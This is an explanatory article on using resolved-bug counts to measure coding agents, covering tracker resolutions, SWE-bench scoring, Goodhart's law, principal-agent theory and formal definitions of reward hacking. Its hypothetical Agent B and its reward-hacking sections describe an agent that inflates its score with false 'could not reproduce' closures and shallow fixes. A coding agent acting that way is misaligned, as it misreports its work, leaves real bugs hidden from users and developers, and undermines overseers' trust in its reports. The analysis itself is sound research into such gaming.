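# Resolved-bug counts as a target for coding agents: false closures, shallow fixes and better measures

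## What does it mean when a bug is marked RESOLVED?

A bug tracker is a database where a software project lists suspected faults in its program. Each entry is a bug report (some trackers say "issue" or "ticket") that describes one problem, including what the user did, what should have happened and what happened instead. Developers mark a report RESOLVED when they have dealt with it. The resolved count is the number of reports that reach RESOLVED in a given period. It is easy to collect because the tracker already stores the data, which makes it a tempting way to measure the performance of whoever does the work.

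Some of that work now falls to coding agents. A coding agent is a language model with tools that reads a repository (a project's code and its history), runs programs and submits changes with little supervision. Given the report "the calendar crashes when I import an event that has no end time", an agent might search the files, start the program, edit a function, run the tests and revise the edit after reading the error log. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 133 studies, describes this loop as one of the two main designs in the field; in the other, the designer fixes the sequence of steps beforehand. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical workflow in which the agent receives a report, writes a patch and submits it with no human review. In such a workflow, the tracker entry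 may be all that anyone sees of the work, and a bug marked RESOLVED may not be fixed.

### One report, from filing to closure

Suppose the calendar project uses Bugzilla, an open-source bug tracker. *Bug Life Cycle*, a guide for contributors to the WebKit browser engine, describes how a report moves through it. The crash report starts as UNCONFIRMED. Someone with the right to confirm bugs reads it and, if the crash also happens in the latest code, changes it to NEW. The developer who owns that part of the program moves it to ASSIGNED once satisfied that the problem is real. Somebody attaches a patch, a file that lists the lines to change, and a reviewer either approves it or explains what is wrong with it. The report becomes FIXED only after a committer has put the patch into the project's source code.

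After a bug is marked RESOLVED, the fix still has to be checked. Usually the person who filed the report builds the new version and tries the import again. If the event loads, the report becomes VERIFIED, then CLOSED after a public release includes the fix. If the program still crashes, the report becomes REOPENED and goes back to the author of the patch.

A bug report's status field shows where the report stands, and its resolution field shows why work on it stopped. According to Bugzilla's *Understanding a Bug*, the two together define the state of a bug, though each installation may have its own list of values. In *Bug Statuses*, Mozilla's reference for Firefox's bug tracker, RESOLVED means that someone has chosen a resolution but quality assurance has not yet checked it. A team that counts reports as they reach RESOLVED therefore counts them before that check.

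Mozilla's resolutions are these:

- FIXED: developers have checked a fix into the code and tested it.
- DUPLICATE: an earlier report describes exactly the same problem. Two different bugs with one underlying cause should stay separate, with a link between them. (WebKit is looser here and accepts a shared cause as grounds for DUPLICATE.)
- INVALID: the behaviour is not a bug.
- WONTFIX: the bug is real and the project will never fix it.
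- WORKSFORME: every attempt to reproduce the bug failed and the code gives no clue to it, or the bug was there once and has since gone away.
- INCOMPLETE: the report is too vague to act on, or nobody has enough information to say whether the bug is still there.
- MOVED: the work continues in another tracker.

Jira, Atlassian's commercial tracker, has a similar set of resolutions. Atlassian's 2013 guide *What is an Issue* says, "An issue can be resolved in many ways, only one of them being 'Fixed'." Jira's counterpart to WORKSFORME is "Cannot Reproduce". Its current definition, in Atlassian's *What are work item statuses, priorities, and resolutions?*, also covers reports with too little information, which Mozilla would file under INCOMPLETE, and asks people to reopen the report if more information turns up. "Cannot Reproduce" can therefore mean either that a developer tried and failed to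 reproduce the bug or that the report lacked the information needed to try.

### Most closures without a fix are legitimate

A resolution other than FIXED can be legitimate. Users report bugs that others have already reported, problems in old versions, and behaviour that the developers intended. Gloaguen and colleagues cite an estimate that duplicates can account for up to 49% of all bug reports. WORKSFORME is also common. The 2021 study *Why are Some Bugs Non-Reproducible?* found 1,600 recent reports with this tag in Firefox and the programming environment Eclipse.

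Mozilla's developers once disagreed over whether to mark a bug WORKSFORME or FIXED when it had disappeared for unknown reasons. In *"A Bug's Life Cycle" is misleading about WORKSFORME vs FIXED*, jruderman pointed out that the documentation reserved WORKSFORME for bugs that nobody could ever reproduce, while developers also used it for bugs that had existed and then vanished. One participant wanted to mark the vanished bugs FIXED, because WORKSFORME could sound like a complaint about the user's report. Another preferred WORKSFORME because he wanted to know how many patches people had written for each release. A third wanted to be able to return to bugs that had disappeared without explanation. About four years after jruderman's complaint, Mozilla added the developers' usage to the definition. WORKSFORME is therefore the accurate label for a vanished bug, since FIXED would imply a repair that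 nobody can identify.

Mozilla's permissions reflect the same concern. About a decade ago, a user objected that the tracker let him close his own report as INVALID, WONTFIX, DUPLICATE or WORKSFORME but not as FIXED. Mozilla replied that the restriction was deliberate, because FIXED generally means that a code change resolved the issue, and many reporters had set it when no code had changed. Users with wider editing rights can set it. *Fix permissions model*, a proposal by gerv that Bugzilla's developers marked as carried out, gave the assignee the right to edit any aspect of a bug. If the assignee is an agent with the same rights, it can choose the resolution for its own work.

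Closing a bug is easier on GitHub, where much open-source development takes place. According to GitHub's *Closing an issue*, people can close any issue they opened themselves, and project owners, collaborators and people with triage rights can also close other people's. Giving a reason is optional. An agent with command-line access can close an issue with a single command. GitHub's *gh-issue-close* manual lists the available reasons as "completed", "not planned" and "duplicate", so there is no separate reason for a bug that nobody could reproduce.

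A plain count of resolved issues hides these distinctions. Atlassian's *Working with workflows* explains that Jira treats an issue as closed once its resolution field holds any value, whether Fixed or Cannot Reproduce, regardless of its status. The standard "Created vs Resolved" report uses the same field. Atlassian's *Best practices on using the "Resolution" field in Jira Cloud* warns administrators against creating a resolution named "Unresolved", because Jira would count every issue with that value as resolved. Splitting the count by resolution helps only if someone chose the resolution carefully, but the same guide describes a set-up in which Jira fills in a preset value whenever an issue moves to "Done".

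### "Resolved" on a benchmark

Researchers who test coding agents use "resolved" in another sense. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known design for a coding-agent benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring. Each task is built and scored in four steps.

1. **A real report.** Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved a GitHub issue and that also changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without the rest of the change, and dropped every case in which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks, some of them requests for new features.
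2. **The old code.** The agent receives the text of the issue, 195 words on average, and the repository as it stood before the developers' fix. An average repository has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, leaving out the tests.
3. **The agent's patch.** The agent edits the code. The developers' own accepted fix, the reference patch, is not part of what it receives. It averages 33 changed lines in one or two files, so much of the difficulty lies in finding the place. Nor does the agent see the tests that will decide the result, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* notes in its account of the method.
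4. **Held-out tests.** The scoring program applies the patch and runs those hidden tests. One group failed on the old code and passed after the reference patch, so it checks for the reported problem. The other group passed both before and after, and checks that the agent has broken nothing else; a median of 51 tests per task do this job. The task counts as resolved if the patch applies and every test passes.

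In Gloaguen and colleagues' notation, *R* is the old code, *X* is the agent's patch, *T* is the set of held-out tests, and *R* ∘ *X* is the code after the patch. A task scores 1 if *R* ∘ *X* passes every test in *T*, and 0 otherwise. The benchmark resolution rate is the average score over all tasks.

SWE-bench and a bug tracker count different outcomes as "resolved". Every SWE-bench task comes from a report that led to a merged change, so every task needs new code. An agent that submits no code change (abstention) leaves the first group of tests failing and scores zero. Closing the calendar report as "could not reproduce" would therefore score zero on the benchmark but add one to the tracker's count of resolved bugs. Because tasks are selected this way, the benchmark includes no reports that an agent should close without changing the code, although such reports are common in real trackers.

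A patch that only hides the symptom can still count as resolving the bug. Only 40% of SWE-bench tasks have more than one test aimed at the reported problem, and the rest have just one. Researchers call any patch that passes the tests used to judge it a plausible patch, whether or not it is correct. The difference between plausible and correct mattered little in 2023, when Claude 2, the best model in the SWE-bench paper's main comparison, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. It matters much more now that frontier models have gone from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months on the public part of SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark built along the same lines, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, which also reports an audit of the tasks for flaws. Exposure to the tasks during training is another problem, and OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives it as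 the reason for dropping that human-checked subset of the original benchmark.

### What can go wrong with a closure

The calendar crash illustrates the remaining terms. Suppose one function looks up an event's end time and returns nothing when the event has none. The import screen and the week view both crash when they try to calculate with the missing end time.

The root cause is the fault in the code that, once corrected, stops the reported failure and its close variants. Here it is the function, and if a developer makes it return a sensible default, both screens work. A shallow fix removes the reported symptom but leaves the cause in place. For example, an agent might make the import screen skip any event that triggers an error. The import then stops crashing, but the event silently disappears, and the week view still crashes when such an event arrives by email. A false closure is the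 closing of a report as needing no fix when the bug is still present. This happens if an agent tries the import with a sample file in which every event has an end time, sees no crash and enters WORKSFORME.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target. Hillel Wayne's newsletter issue *Goodhart's Law in Software Engineering* uses bug counts to illustrate a weak and a strong version of the law. In the weak version, people game the number. If the target is fewer bugs in the tracker, they "start spuriously closing bugs just to get the number down", and the calendar report would be easy to close that way. In the strong version, even honest pursuit of the number does harm if it goes far enough, because the number is only a proxy for reliable software. Wayne says he has seen fixes that made a system less reliable without producing any new entry in the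 tracker. The import screen that silently drops events could easily be one, since a user who never notices the missing appointment won't report it.

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure in a way that defeats its purpose. An agent that earns a point per closure is hacking its reward if it marks the calendar crash WORKSFORME without starting the program because that is the easiest way to earn the point. But an agent could also make the same false closure because it couldn't get the program to run (inability), or because it ran the program on the wrong file and drew the wrong conclusion (honest error). The tracker shows WORKSFORME in all three cases, so telling them apart requires a record of what the agent did.

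The table gives five ways in which the calendar report could end.

| Closure | What happened | Added to the resolved count | Result for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| True fix (FIXED) | The agent corrects the function that looks up the end time | 1 | The import works, and so does the week view |
| Shallow fix (FIXED) | The agent makes the import screen skip the event | 1 | No crash on import, but the event is missing and the week view can still crash |
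| Correct "could not reproduce" (WORKSFORME) | The user has an old version, and the crash no longer occurs in the current code | 1 | An update solves the problem |
| False "could not reproduce" (WORKSFORME) | The agent tests with a file that cannot trigger the crash | 1 | The crash remains, and the user has to argue for reopening |
| Wrong duplicate (DUPLICATE) | The agent links the report to an older one about crashes on very large files | 1 | The crash remains, even after developers fix the older bug |

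## Why does rewarding the count favour closing over fixing?

A false closure adds as much to the resolved count as a true fix and takes far less work. An agent that earns a point per closure can therefore raise its score by doing less for each bug. How much it gains depends on how long each kind of closure takes.

### A hundred bugs and a hundred hours

Suppose a tracker holds 100 reports of real, unfixed bugs, and an agent has 100 hours to work on them. A true fix takes 5 hours, a shallow fix takes 1 hour and a false closure takes 12 minutes. The hours could instead be a computing budget, as long as it is too small to fix everything.

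Agent A finds the root cause of every bug. Agent B closes most reports as "could not reproduce" after a quick look, patches the symptom in a few others and fixes the rest properly.

| Kind of closure | Time for one | Points per hour | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True fix | 5 hours | 0.2 | 20 (100 hours) | 15 (75 hours) |
| Shallow fix | 1 hour | 1 | 0 | 10 (10 hours) |
| False closure | 12 minutes | 5 | 0 | 75 (15 hours) |
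| Resolved count | | | 20 | 100 |

Agent B scores five times as high as Agent A with a quarter fewer true fixes. It made five fewer true fixes and used the 25 hours this saved to make 85 shortcut closures. The tracker is also less useful afterwards. Agent A leaves 80 bugs in the program, all with open reports. Agent B leaves 85 bugs and no open reports, so a developer looking through the tracker for work won't find them.

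Even Agent B could have reached the same count in less time. Its 15 true fixes took 75 hours, and 15 more false closures would have earned the same points in 3 hours.

The exact times matter little, because the count favours a shortcut whenever it takes less time per point than a fix. That incentive would disappear if an agent needed as long to write "could not reproduce" as to repair the fault. The assumption that all 100 bugs are real matters more. In an ordinary tracker, many reports deserve to be closed without a fix, so a very good agent might also reach a high count with many WORKSFORME entries, and nobody could tell it from Agent B by the count alone.

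### Piece rates without an inspector

Economists call this kind of problem moral hazard, which *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) defines as arising when an agent's action takes effort or resources and other people can observe it only imperfectly. The tracker shows that a bug was closed as WORKSFORME, but not whether the agent spent two minutes or two hours trying to reproduce the crash.

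*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard analysis of work with several parts. Earlier models dealt with how hard a worker would work for a given reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom pointed out that the reward also affects how the worker divides attention between duties. If a factory pays by the piece and can't easily measure quality, workers may make more pieces of lower quality.

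In their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and only the output of task 2 can be measured. How tired the worker gets depends only on the total effort, not on how it is divided. Pay is α*x* + β, where *x* is the measured output of task 2, α is the rate per unit and β is a fixed wage. If α is above zero, only time on task 2 earns extra money, so the worker spends every hour on it. If α is below zero, the worker avoids task 2. The worker is indifferent between the tasks, and so willing to split the time as the employer asks, only when α is zero.

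Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a homeowner who hires a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail, and the job is worthless without at least some of it. They prove that the best contract is then a fixed wage, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes that people will do some work without a bonus.

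With bug reports, closing is the measured task and finding the cause is the unmeasured one. A shallow fix is like the factory's low-quality pieces. A false closure is closer to another case the model allows for, in which a worker raises the measure by doing something the employer never wanted. Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is manipulating accounting figures.

In the model, a bonus does less harm when effort on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, and the measured task should then be rewarded more strongly. This is partly true of debugging, since an agent that finds a reliable way to trigger the calendar crash has made progress towards both a fix and a well-founded closure. But an agent can close the report falsely without reproducing the crash, so a reward for closures does nothing to encourage that step. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing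 and that employers who use them often monitor quality carefully, whereas a point per closure is a piece rate without that monitoring.

Two papers extend this reasoning to AI, although a coding agent has no wage and doesn't get tired. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that the analogy holds because designers of AI reward functions, like people who write contracts, unavoidably leave things out. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's result directly to AI agents.

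Zhuang (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, gives a version of this result without wages. The model has an agent with limited resources whose reward covers only some of the things its user values. Under certain conditions, continuing to optimise that reward makes the user's overall outcome arbitrarily bad, because the agent keeps moving resources away from whatever the reward leaves out. In the 100-hour example, the limited resource is time, and the reward leaves out whether the bug is gone.

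### How a bug count and the goal come apart

Kaner's *Don't Use Bug Counts to Measure Testers* calls a number like the resolved-bug count a surrogate measure, meaning an easy number used in place of an attribute nobody knows how to measure. He argues that anyone who uses one needs a theory that predicts its side effects. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) offers part of such a theory. It distinguishes four ways in which pressure on a measure makes it stop tracking the goal, and all four can happen to a resolved-bug count.

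The mildest form of Goodhart's law is regressional. A measure equals the goal plus some noise, so picking the highest score also picks a lot of noise. Suppose a team tries twenty agents for a month and keeps the one with the most closures. That agent is probably better than average, but it probably also had an easy batch of reports and will close fewer the next month. Manheim and Garrabrant say that any inexact measure has this effect.

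Extremal failure happens when scores go outside the range in which they were found to track the goal. No agent in the 100-hour example can make more than 20 true fixes. Up to a score of 20, a higher count may well mean more fixing. Above 20, some of the closures must be shortcuts, and an agent with a score of 100 has made at most 16 true fixes and possibly none. A manager who learned from slow, careful developers that closures track fixes would be badly wrong to assume the same of a score of 100.

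In causal failure, people who use a measure intervene in a way that breaks its connection to the goal. If a project lead automatically closes every report after 90 days without activity, the count will jump even though the code has not changed. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) illustrates the mistake behind such interventions with a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, starts grading them on the number of questions, and gets questions that disrupt the lesson. Closures likewise accompany fixes in a well-run project, but closing a report does not fix the bug.

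The fourth variant is adversarial and needs a second party with its own goals. One form resembles Campbell's law, the social scientist Donald Campbell's warning that people corrupt the indicators used to make decisions about them. A vendor that knows customers compare products by resolved count can tune its agent to close reports readily. Another form is the cobra effect, named after a story, which Manheim and Garrabrant doubt, that the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In this form, the reward gives the agent a reason to change something that had been roughly constant. In a bug tracker, that could be how carefully people choose a resolution. The nearest equivalent to breeding cobras would be an agent that files trivial reports to close them.

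The damage depends on the size of the gap between measure and goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call a case "weak" when too much optimisation is merely useless for the goal and "strong" when it does harm. (Wayne's newsletter used the same two words in a different sense.) They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps occur, and that a long tail of large gaps makes harm more likely. A team whose wrong closures all concern misaligned buttons is therefore better off than one that occasionally wrongly closes a report of lost data. Agent B's case is harmful by the simplest test, because its true fixes fell from 20 to 15.

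### When is a count safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn the question into mathematics. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing what to do in each situation. Let *J*₁ be the score that a policy earns on the measure and *J*₂ its score on the true goal. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

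A measure is hackable if there is at least one pair of policies, π and π′, where switching from π to π′ raises the measure but worsens the outcome. If the goal is the number of true fixes, the resolved count is hackable, because switching from agent A to agent B raises the count from 20 to 100 while true fixes drop from 20 to 15.

A measure can omit something without becoming hackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, no change that raises its score makes the house dirtier overall. If it earns a point only for the attic, it will choose a clean attic over a clean bedroom and kitchen, leaving the owner with one clean room instead of two. Roughly, an omission is harmless when everything omitted matters less in total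 than any single thing included. The resolved count omits whether the bug still exists, which is what the user cares about most.

Their main theorem is that, across all possible policies, including those that choose at random, a measure is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true goal does, or if either the measure or the goal gives every policy the same score. Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage meets the second condition. It works for a contractor who is willing to do some work anyway, but a coding agent can't learn from training that gives every attempt the same reward.

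When the agent has only a finite set of policies to choose from, at least one imperfect but informative measure is always unhackable, though a team still has to find it. Skalse and colleagues conclude that the practical remedies are to restrict what the agent can do or to limit how hard anyone optimises the measure.

One such restriction would be to stop the agent from closing a report without a code change. This would prevent Agent B's 75 false closures, but shallow fixes would still raise its score. In 100 hours, an agent could make 10 true fixes and 50 shallow ones and score 60, three times Agent A's score with half as many true fixes. SWE-bench has a similar restriction, because an agent that submits no patch scores zero. If Agent B's shallow fixes passed the held-out tests, it would still beat Agent A there by 25 to 20.

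Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", since one bad pair of policies is enough to rule out a measure, even if no agent would ever find that pair. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead starts from a base policy under which the measure tracks the goal, and counts an optimised policy as reward hacking only if it does worse on the true goal than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

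With Agent A as the base, Agent B is hacking, because it made 15 true fixes to Agent A's 20. If the base is instead a previous agent that made only 10 true fixes, Agent B is an improvement. Its 75 false closures then don't make it a hacker, unless the team's true goal also subtracts something for each real bug that a false closure removes from the tracker. A team that adopts this definition should therefore decide beforehand how much to subtract for each false closure.

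### How a number gets into an agent's behaviour

A count on a dashboard can affect an agent's behaviour only indirectly, by three routes. Only some of these require the agent to know about the count.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. If each closed report scores one point, an attempt that quickly closes a report as WORKSFORME scores the same as one that fixes the bug, and is less likely to run out of time. Training then makes quick closure more likely, even if the model doesn't know that closed reports are being counted.

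Sometimes the score comes from a second model trained to judge quality, and that model can learn to reward features that merely tend to accompany quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the hypothetical example of a judge that favours long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Optimising against such a judge makes answers longer without making them better. A judge of bug closures could similarly come to favour long, confident closing comments.

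Instructions can encourage closing over fixing more directly. A team might tell its agent to "resolve as many reports as possible by Friday". This has an effect only if the agent reads the target and acts on it. It also makes blame hard to assign, because a report closed as WORKSFORME counts as resolved in a bug tracker, so an agent that closes reports this way has literally followed the instruction.

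The third route is selection. A team tries several models or prompts, compares their counts and keeps the one with the highest. Selection alone is enough to produce Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional and extremal failures. Wayne's *Goodhart's Law in Software Engineering* uses the example of the peacock's tail. Peahens choose mates by plumage, so over generations the plumage grows even though it makes the bird less fit, and no peacock knows the criterion. Wayne adds that biologists still argue about what the tail is for. Similarly, a prompt that happens to include "be decisive and avoid leaving reports open" may win the comparison even if its author never thought about false closures.

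Selection can therefore produce Agent B without any intent to exploit the count. An agent may often fail to start the program and then honestly conclude that the bug isn't there. Each bug it closes this way raises its count, so a team that chooses by resolved count will prefer it to a more capable agent that keeps looking.

The routes also call for different precautions. Manheim suggests secrecy as one defence, because people who don't know how they are measured distort the measure less. Hiding the count from an agent prevents distortion through instructions, but does little about training or selection, where the count takes effect without the agent's knowledge.

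### Where the argument breaks down

None of this proves that a particular agent will close bugs falsely. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable measure is far from a guarantee of hacking, and they cite experiments by Pan and co-workers in which optimising a deliberately flawed reward led to hacking in five of nine settings. An agent may not respond to the count, and the count cannot affect its behaviour if nobody trained the agent on it, told the agent about it or used it to choose the agent. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* treats the response as an open question. It varies the share of the return that each agent receives and tests whether the agent's effort changes where economic theory predicts. The adversarial variant also takes some skill. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the models studied in 2022 were too weak to manipulate their measure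 actively, but later ones might be able to.

The argument would also fail if false closures were easy to detect, because they would stop raising the agent's score once checks caught enough of them and each one caught lost the agent more than a point. But checking takes time. If a developer needed an hour to test each "could not reproduce", checking Agent B's 75 false closures would take 75 hours, three quarters of the time the agent had for the whole job. Users who still see the crash may save developers some of this work, but only if they notice the closure and object.

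A team might answer that its count carries no reward and is there only to inform. Austin (1996) examines this defence closely in *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations*, a book about what he calls dysfunction, in which the measured number improves while the goal suffers. Drawing on interviews with eight experts in software measurement, he separates motivational measurement, which is meant to change what people do, from informational measurement, which is meant to leave their behaviour alone. The same number can serve either purpose. For example, managers can use a project's delay to decide who gets a raise, which makes it motivational, or to decide when to add staff, which makes it informational.

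Austin doubts that a number can stay purely informational for long. The designers of a measurement system usually can't control how others will use the results, and workers know this, so they prepare for being judged by them. He thinks dysfunction is likely unless the measure is perfect or the organisation's culture makes it unthinkable to evaluate people by it. Bach, in *A New Paradigm for Collecting and Interpreting Bug Metrics*, similarly finds some value in studying bug counts, but says that bug metrics used for control tend to bring out dysfunctional behaviour whenever people know they are being measured.

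Austin calls measurement informational when its purpose is to improve a process, as when a manager studies the figures and redesigns how the work gets done. An informational count is safer with coding agents than with people in one respect, because an agent that hasn't been told about the count can't adjust its work with the next evaluation in mind. It is more dangerous in another, because a redesign that would leave human staff in place may give an agent a new prompt or replace its model. If the team keeps whichever version closes the most reports, it is selecting by the count, and it can do this every week without thinking of the number as a target.

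## Did people close bugs wrongly before agents did the work?

Developers closed real bugs by mistake long before coding agents existed, and bug trackers record some of these mistakes, which gives a baseline for judging agents. For example, an agent that wrongly closes one report in fifty would be more accurate than developers who wrongly close one in ten. The record is incomplete because a false closure shows up only if someone later disputes it.

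### How often developers fail to reproduce a bug

Erfani Joorabchi, Mirzaaghaei and Mesbah (2014), in *Works For Me! Characterizing Non-reproducible Bug Reports*, collected 188,319 bug reports from six trackers. Five belong to open-source projects and the sixth to a mobile-app company in Vancouver. Developers had marked 32,124 of the reports, or 17%, as non-reproducible at least once. (The term covers WORKSFORME, "Cannot Reproduce" and similar resolutions.)

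| Tracker | Reports | Marked non-reproducible | Share of those later marked FIXED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 65,408 | 28% | 1% |
| Eclipse | 65,475 | 13% | 4% |
| Moodle (online courses) | 22,175 | 11% | 5% |
| The Vancouver company | 18,024 | 4% | 17% |
| MediaWiki (the software behind Wikipedia) | 9,335 | 12% | 9% |
| Firefox for Android | 7,902 | 15% | 3% |
| All six | 188,319 | 17% | 3% |

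More than half of the non-reproducible reports came from Firefox, and without it the non-reproducible share falls to 11%. The researchers also dropped duplicates, invalid reports and feature requests before counting, so non-reproducible reports would be a smaller share of everything users filed. An agent that closes 15% of its reports as "could not reproduce" would be unremarkable on Firefox for Android but alarming at the company.

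To find out why the bugs would not appear, the researchers read 1,643 of the reports and sorted them by cause:

- Already fixed through another change (45%). One Firefox developer chose this resolution because nobody knew which code change had fixed the bug.
- Different environment (24%). The problem depended on something on the user's side, such as a browser extension, a corrupted installation or a network setting.
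- Too little information (14%).
- Conflicting expectations (12%). The program did what its developers intended, and the user had expected something else.
- Intermittent behaviour (3%).
- Other causes, such as the reporter's own mistakes (2%).

So nearly half of these closures were for bugs that had already disappeared, a use that Mozilla eventually wrote into its definition of WORKSFORME. The exact shares may be off because the sample overrepresents the company, which supplied 643 of the 1,643 reports sampled but only 2% of all the non-reproducible ones.

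Developers typically took a long time to close non-reproducible reports. The median one stayed active for 154 days, against 40 for other reports, and drew three comments, the same as the others. One Eclipse report drew 62 comments from 28 people. Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues suggest that developers hesitate to close these reports because they don't want to be responsible if the bug turns out to be real, or because they hope somebody will supply better details. These medians don't show how much work developers did, and some reports may still have been closed hastily. But the typical case is very different from Agent B's 12-minute closures in the 100-hour example.

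### Why 3% is not the rate of false closures

Developers later marked 3% of non-reproducible reports FIXED, but some of those had not been wrongly closed, because they never needed a repair of their own. Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues read 120 of the reports marked FIXED, 20 from each tracker, and found a code patch for 66%. For the rest, somebody had changed the label without changing the code, in about a quarter of cases because the fix for a related bug had solved the problem. Developers therefore reproduced and repaired about 2% of non-reproducible reports.

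The 3% also misses false closures, probably many more than it wrongly includes. If a developer wrongly closes the calendar report, the figure counts that closure only if the user notices, objects, and supplies something that makes the crash appear on the developer's machine, and a developer then fixes the bug under the same report. The figure omits the closure if the user gives up or files a new report, or if the project reopens the report but then declines to fix the bug or marks it DUPLICATE.

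The causes suggest a rough upper limit on wrong closures. If 45% of the closures concerned bugs that had already gone and 12% concerned intended behaviour, at most 43% could have left a real bug in the program, and many of those were probably caused by a faulty extension or a broken installation. The limit is only approximate because some bugs that developers later fixed had first looked like conflicting expectations. The true rate could lie almost anywhere between 2% and 43% of non-reproducible closures, which is too wide a range to use as a standard for agents.

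The later repairs are hard to interpret. The company's 17% may mean that its developers closed reports too hastily, or that its own testers, who filed some of the reports, kept pressing until somebody found the bug.

A single false closure can do a lot of harm, whatever the rate. Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues cite a security hole in Facebook that let anyone post on other users' walls. The person who found it reported it to Facebook before making it public, but the engineers replied that the report lacked the technical detail they needed to reproduce the problem.

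### What developers do when a bug won't appear

*Why are Some Bugs Non-Reproducible?* examines 576 recent WORKSFORME reports from Firefox and Eclipse and identifies 11 factors that can prevent reproduction. About a quarter of the reports had more than one factor. The most common, at about 29%, was duplication, where an earlier report had described the same bug and it had probably already been fixed. The other ten were feature requests filed as bugs, intermittent faults, missing information, unclear specifications, lost performance, lack of cooperation, misuse of memory, defects in third-party software, restricted access, and touch gestures that are hard to imitate.

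Intermittent faults made up 26% of the factors in Firefox and 3% in Eclipse, while missing information made up 2% in Firefox and 14% in Eclipse. One run without the bug is therefore weaker evidence in Firefox that it doesn't exist, because it may not appear every time. Asking the reporter for more information is more likely to help in Eclipse.

Several of these factors leave a real bug in the program. For example, a developer without a Netflix account can't check a Firefox fault that appears only on Netflix. A coding agent that works in an isolated environment without accounts or a touchscreen would have the same problem. If it then closed the report, it would do so because it couldn't check the fault.

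The authors also asked 13 professional developers, four of them from Mozilla, how they handle such reports. When information is missing, they ask for it and close the report as WONTFIX if none arrives within a period such as two weeks. They wait longer for intermittent bugs, for example until 12 weeks have passed without a new sighting. Mozilla reserves WONTFIX for real bugs, so the label is wrong for a report that nobody could assess. A user's failure to reply is also weak evidence that the bug is gone.

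Some of the missing information may already be in the tracker. *Works for Me! Cannot Reproduce* (Rahman, Khomh and Castelluccio, 2022), a longer version of the study, examined 350 reports that developers had failed to reproduce for reasons other than duplication. Of these, 71 were linked to a total of 93 earlier reports, which contained screenshots, test cases, error traces and patches. Developers had made such links by hand over a long period. The researchers built a search tool to find them automatically, and it put a connected report among its top ten results with an accuracy of 31% to 86%. A developer or agent who closes a report for lack of information without searching the tracker may be giving up too early.

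None of this shows how hard anyone tried. The best evidence on that is a survey by Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues, reported in *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Reopened* (2012). In 2009 they wrote to 1,773 Microsoft employees, the most active tenth of the people who had handled Windows Vista bugs, and asked why a bug might be reopened several times before it was fixed. They sorted the 358 replies into six groups, the largest of which concerned bugs that are hard to reproduce.

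One respondent wrote that developers make "a simple repro attempt" before they close such a bug and pay more attention if the reporter comes back. Another complained that "some devs don't spend much time trying to reproduce bugs" and push the work back onto the testers. A third said that hard-to-reproduce bugs eventually time out, return when someone finds how to trigger them, and then are closed again as not worth fixing until a customer hits them.

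Respondents also described shallow fixes. One mentioned patches that address only the symptoms because nobody has understood the root cause. Another said that a developer with a poor report will guess and fix something to make the bug go away, and it isn't always what the reporter ran into. The mistake is more innocent with memory leaks. The team fixes one leak and resolves a report that covers all of them, then reopens it when tests show that the program is still losing memory.

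These are individual recollections, and the question invited them because it was only about reopened bugs. They show that both shortcuts were familiar at Microsoft, but not how common either was. They also don't establish the motive. A developer might make only a brief attempt because of a heavy workload, an honest belief that the report is wrong, or a wish to clear the queue.

### Reopening depends on who complains

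Zimmermann and colleagues also analysed the bug databases of Windows Vista and Windows 7. They kept the absolute reopening rates confidential and gave each group's rate as a multiple of the average. Bugs reported by customers were reopened 1.33 times as often as average in Vista and 1.12 times as often in Windows 7. For bugs found in system tests, which exercise the whole product, the figures were about 1.2 and 1.46. Bugs found by human reviews of code and designs were reopened less often than average (0.85 and 0.66), as were bugs found by tools that scan the code for errors (0.52 and 0.73).

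Customers' bugs are reopened more often partly because they tend to be more complex and few customers know how to write a methodical report. The researchers add that bugs found by scanning tools have low reopening rates partly because there is no human reporter to object when somebody closes them. The customer figures are also less reliable than they look, because once the researchers allowed for other factors, customers' bugs were still more likely to be reopened than bugs from informal testing in Vista, but less likely in Windows 7.

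The reporter's history matters too. The study gives each reporter a reputation score:

reputation = (earlier reports that ended in a fix) / (all earlier reports + 1)

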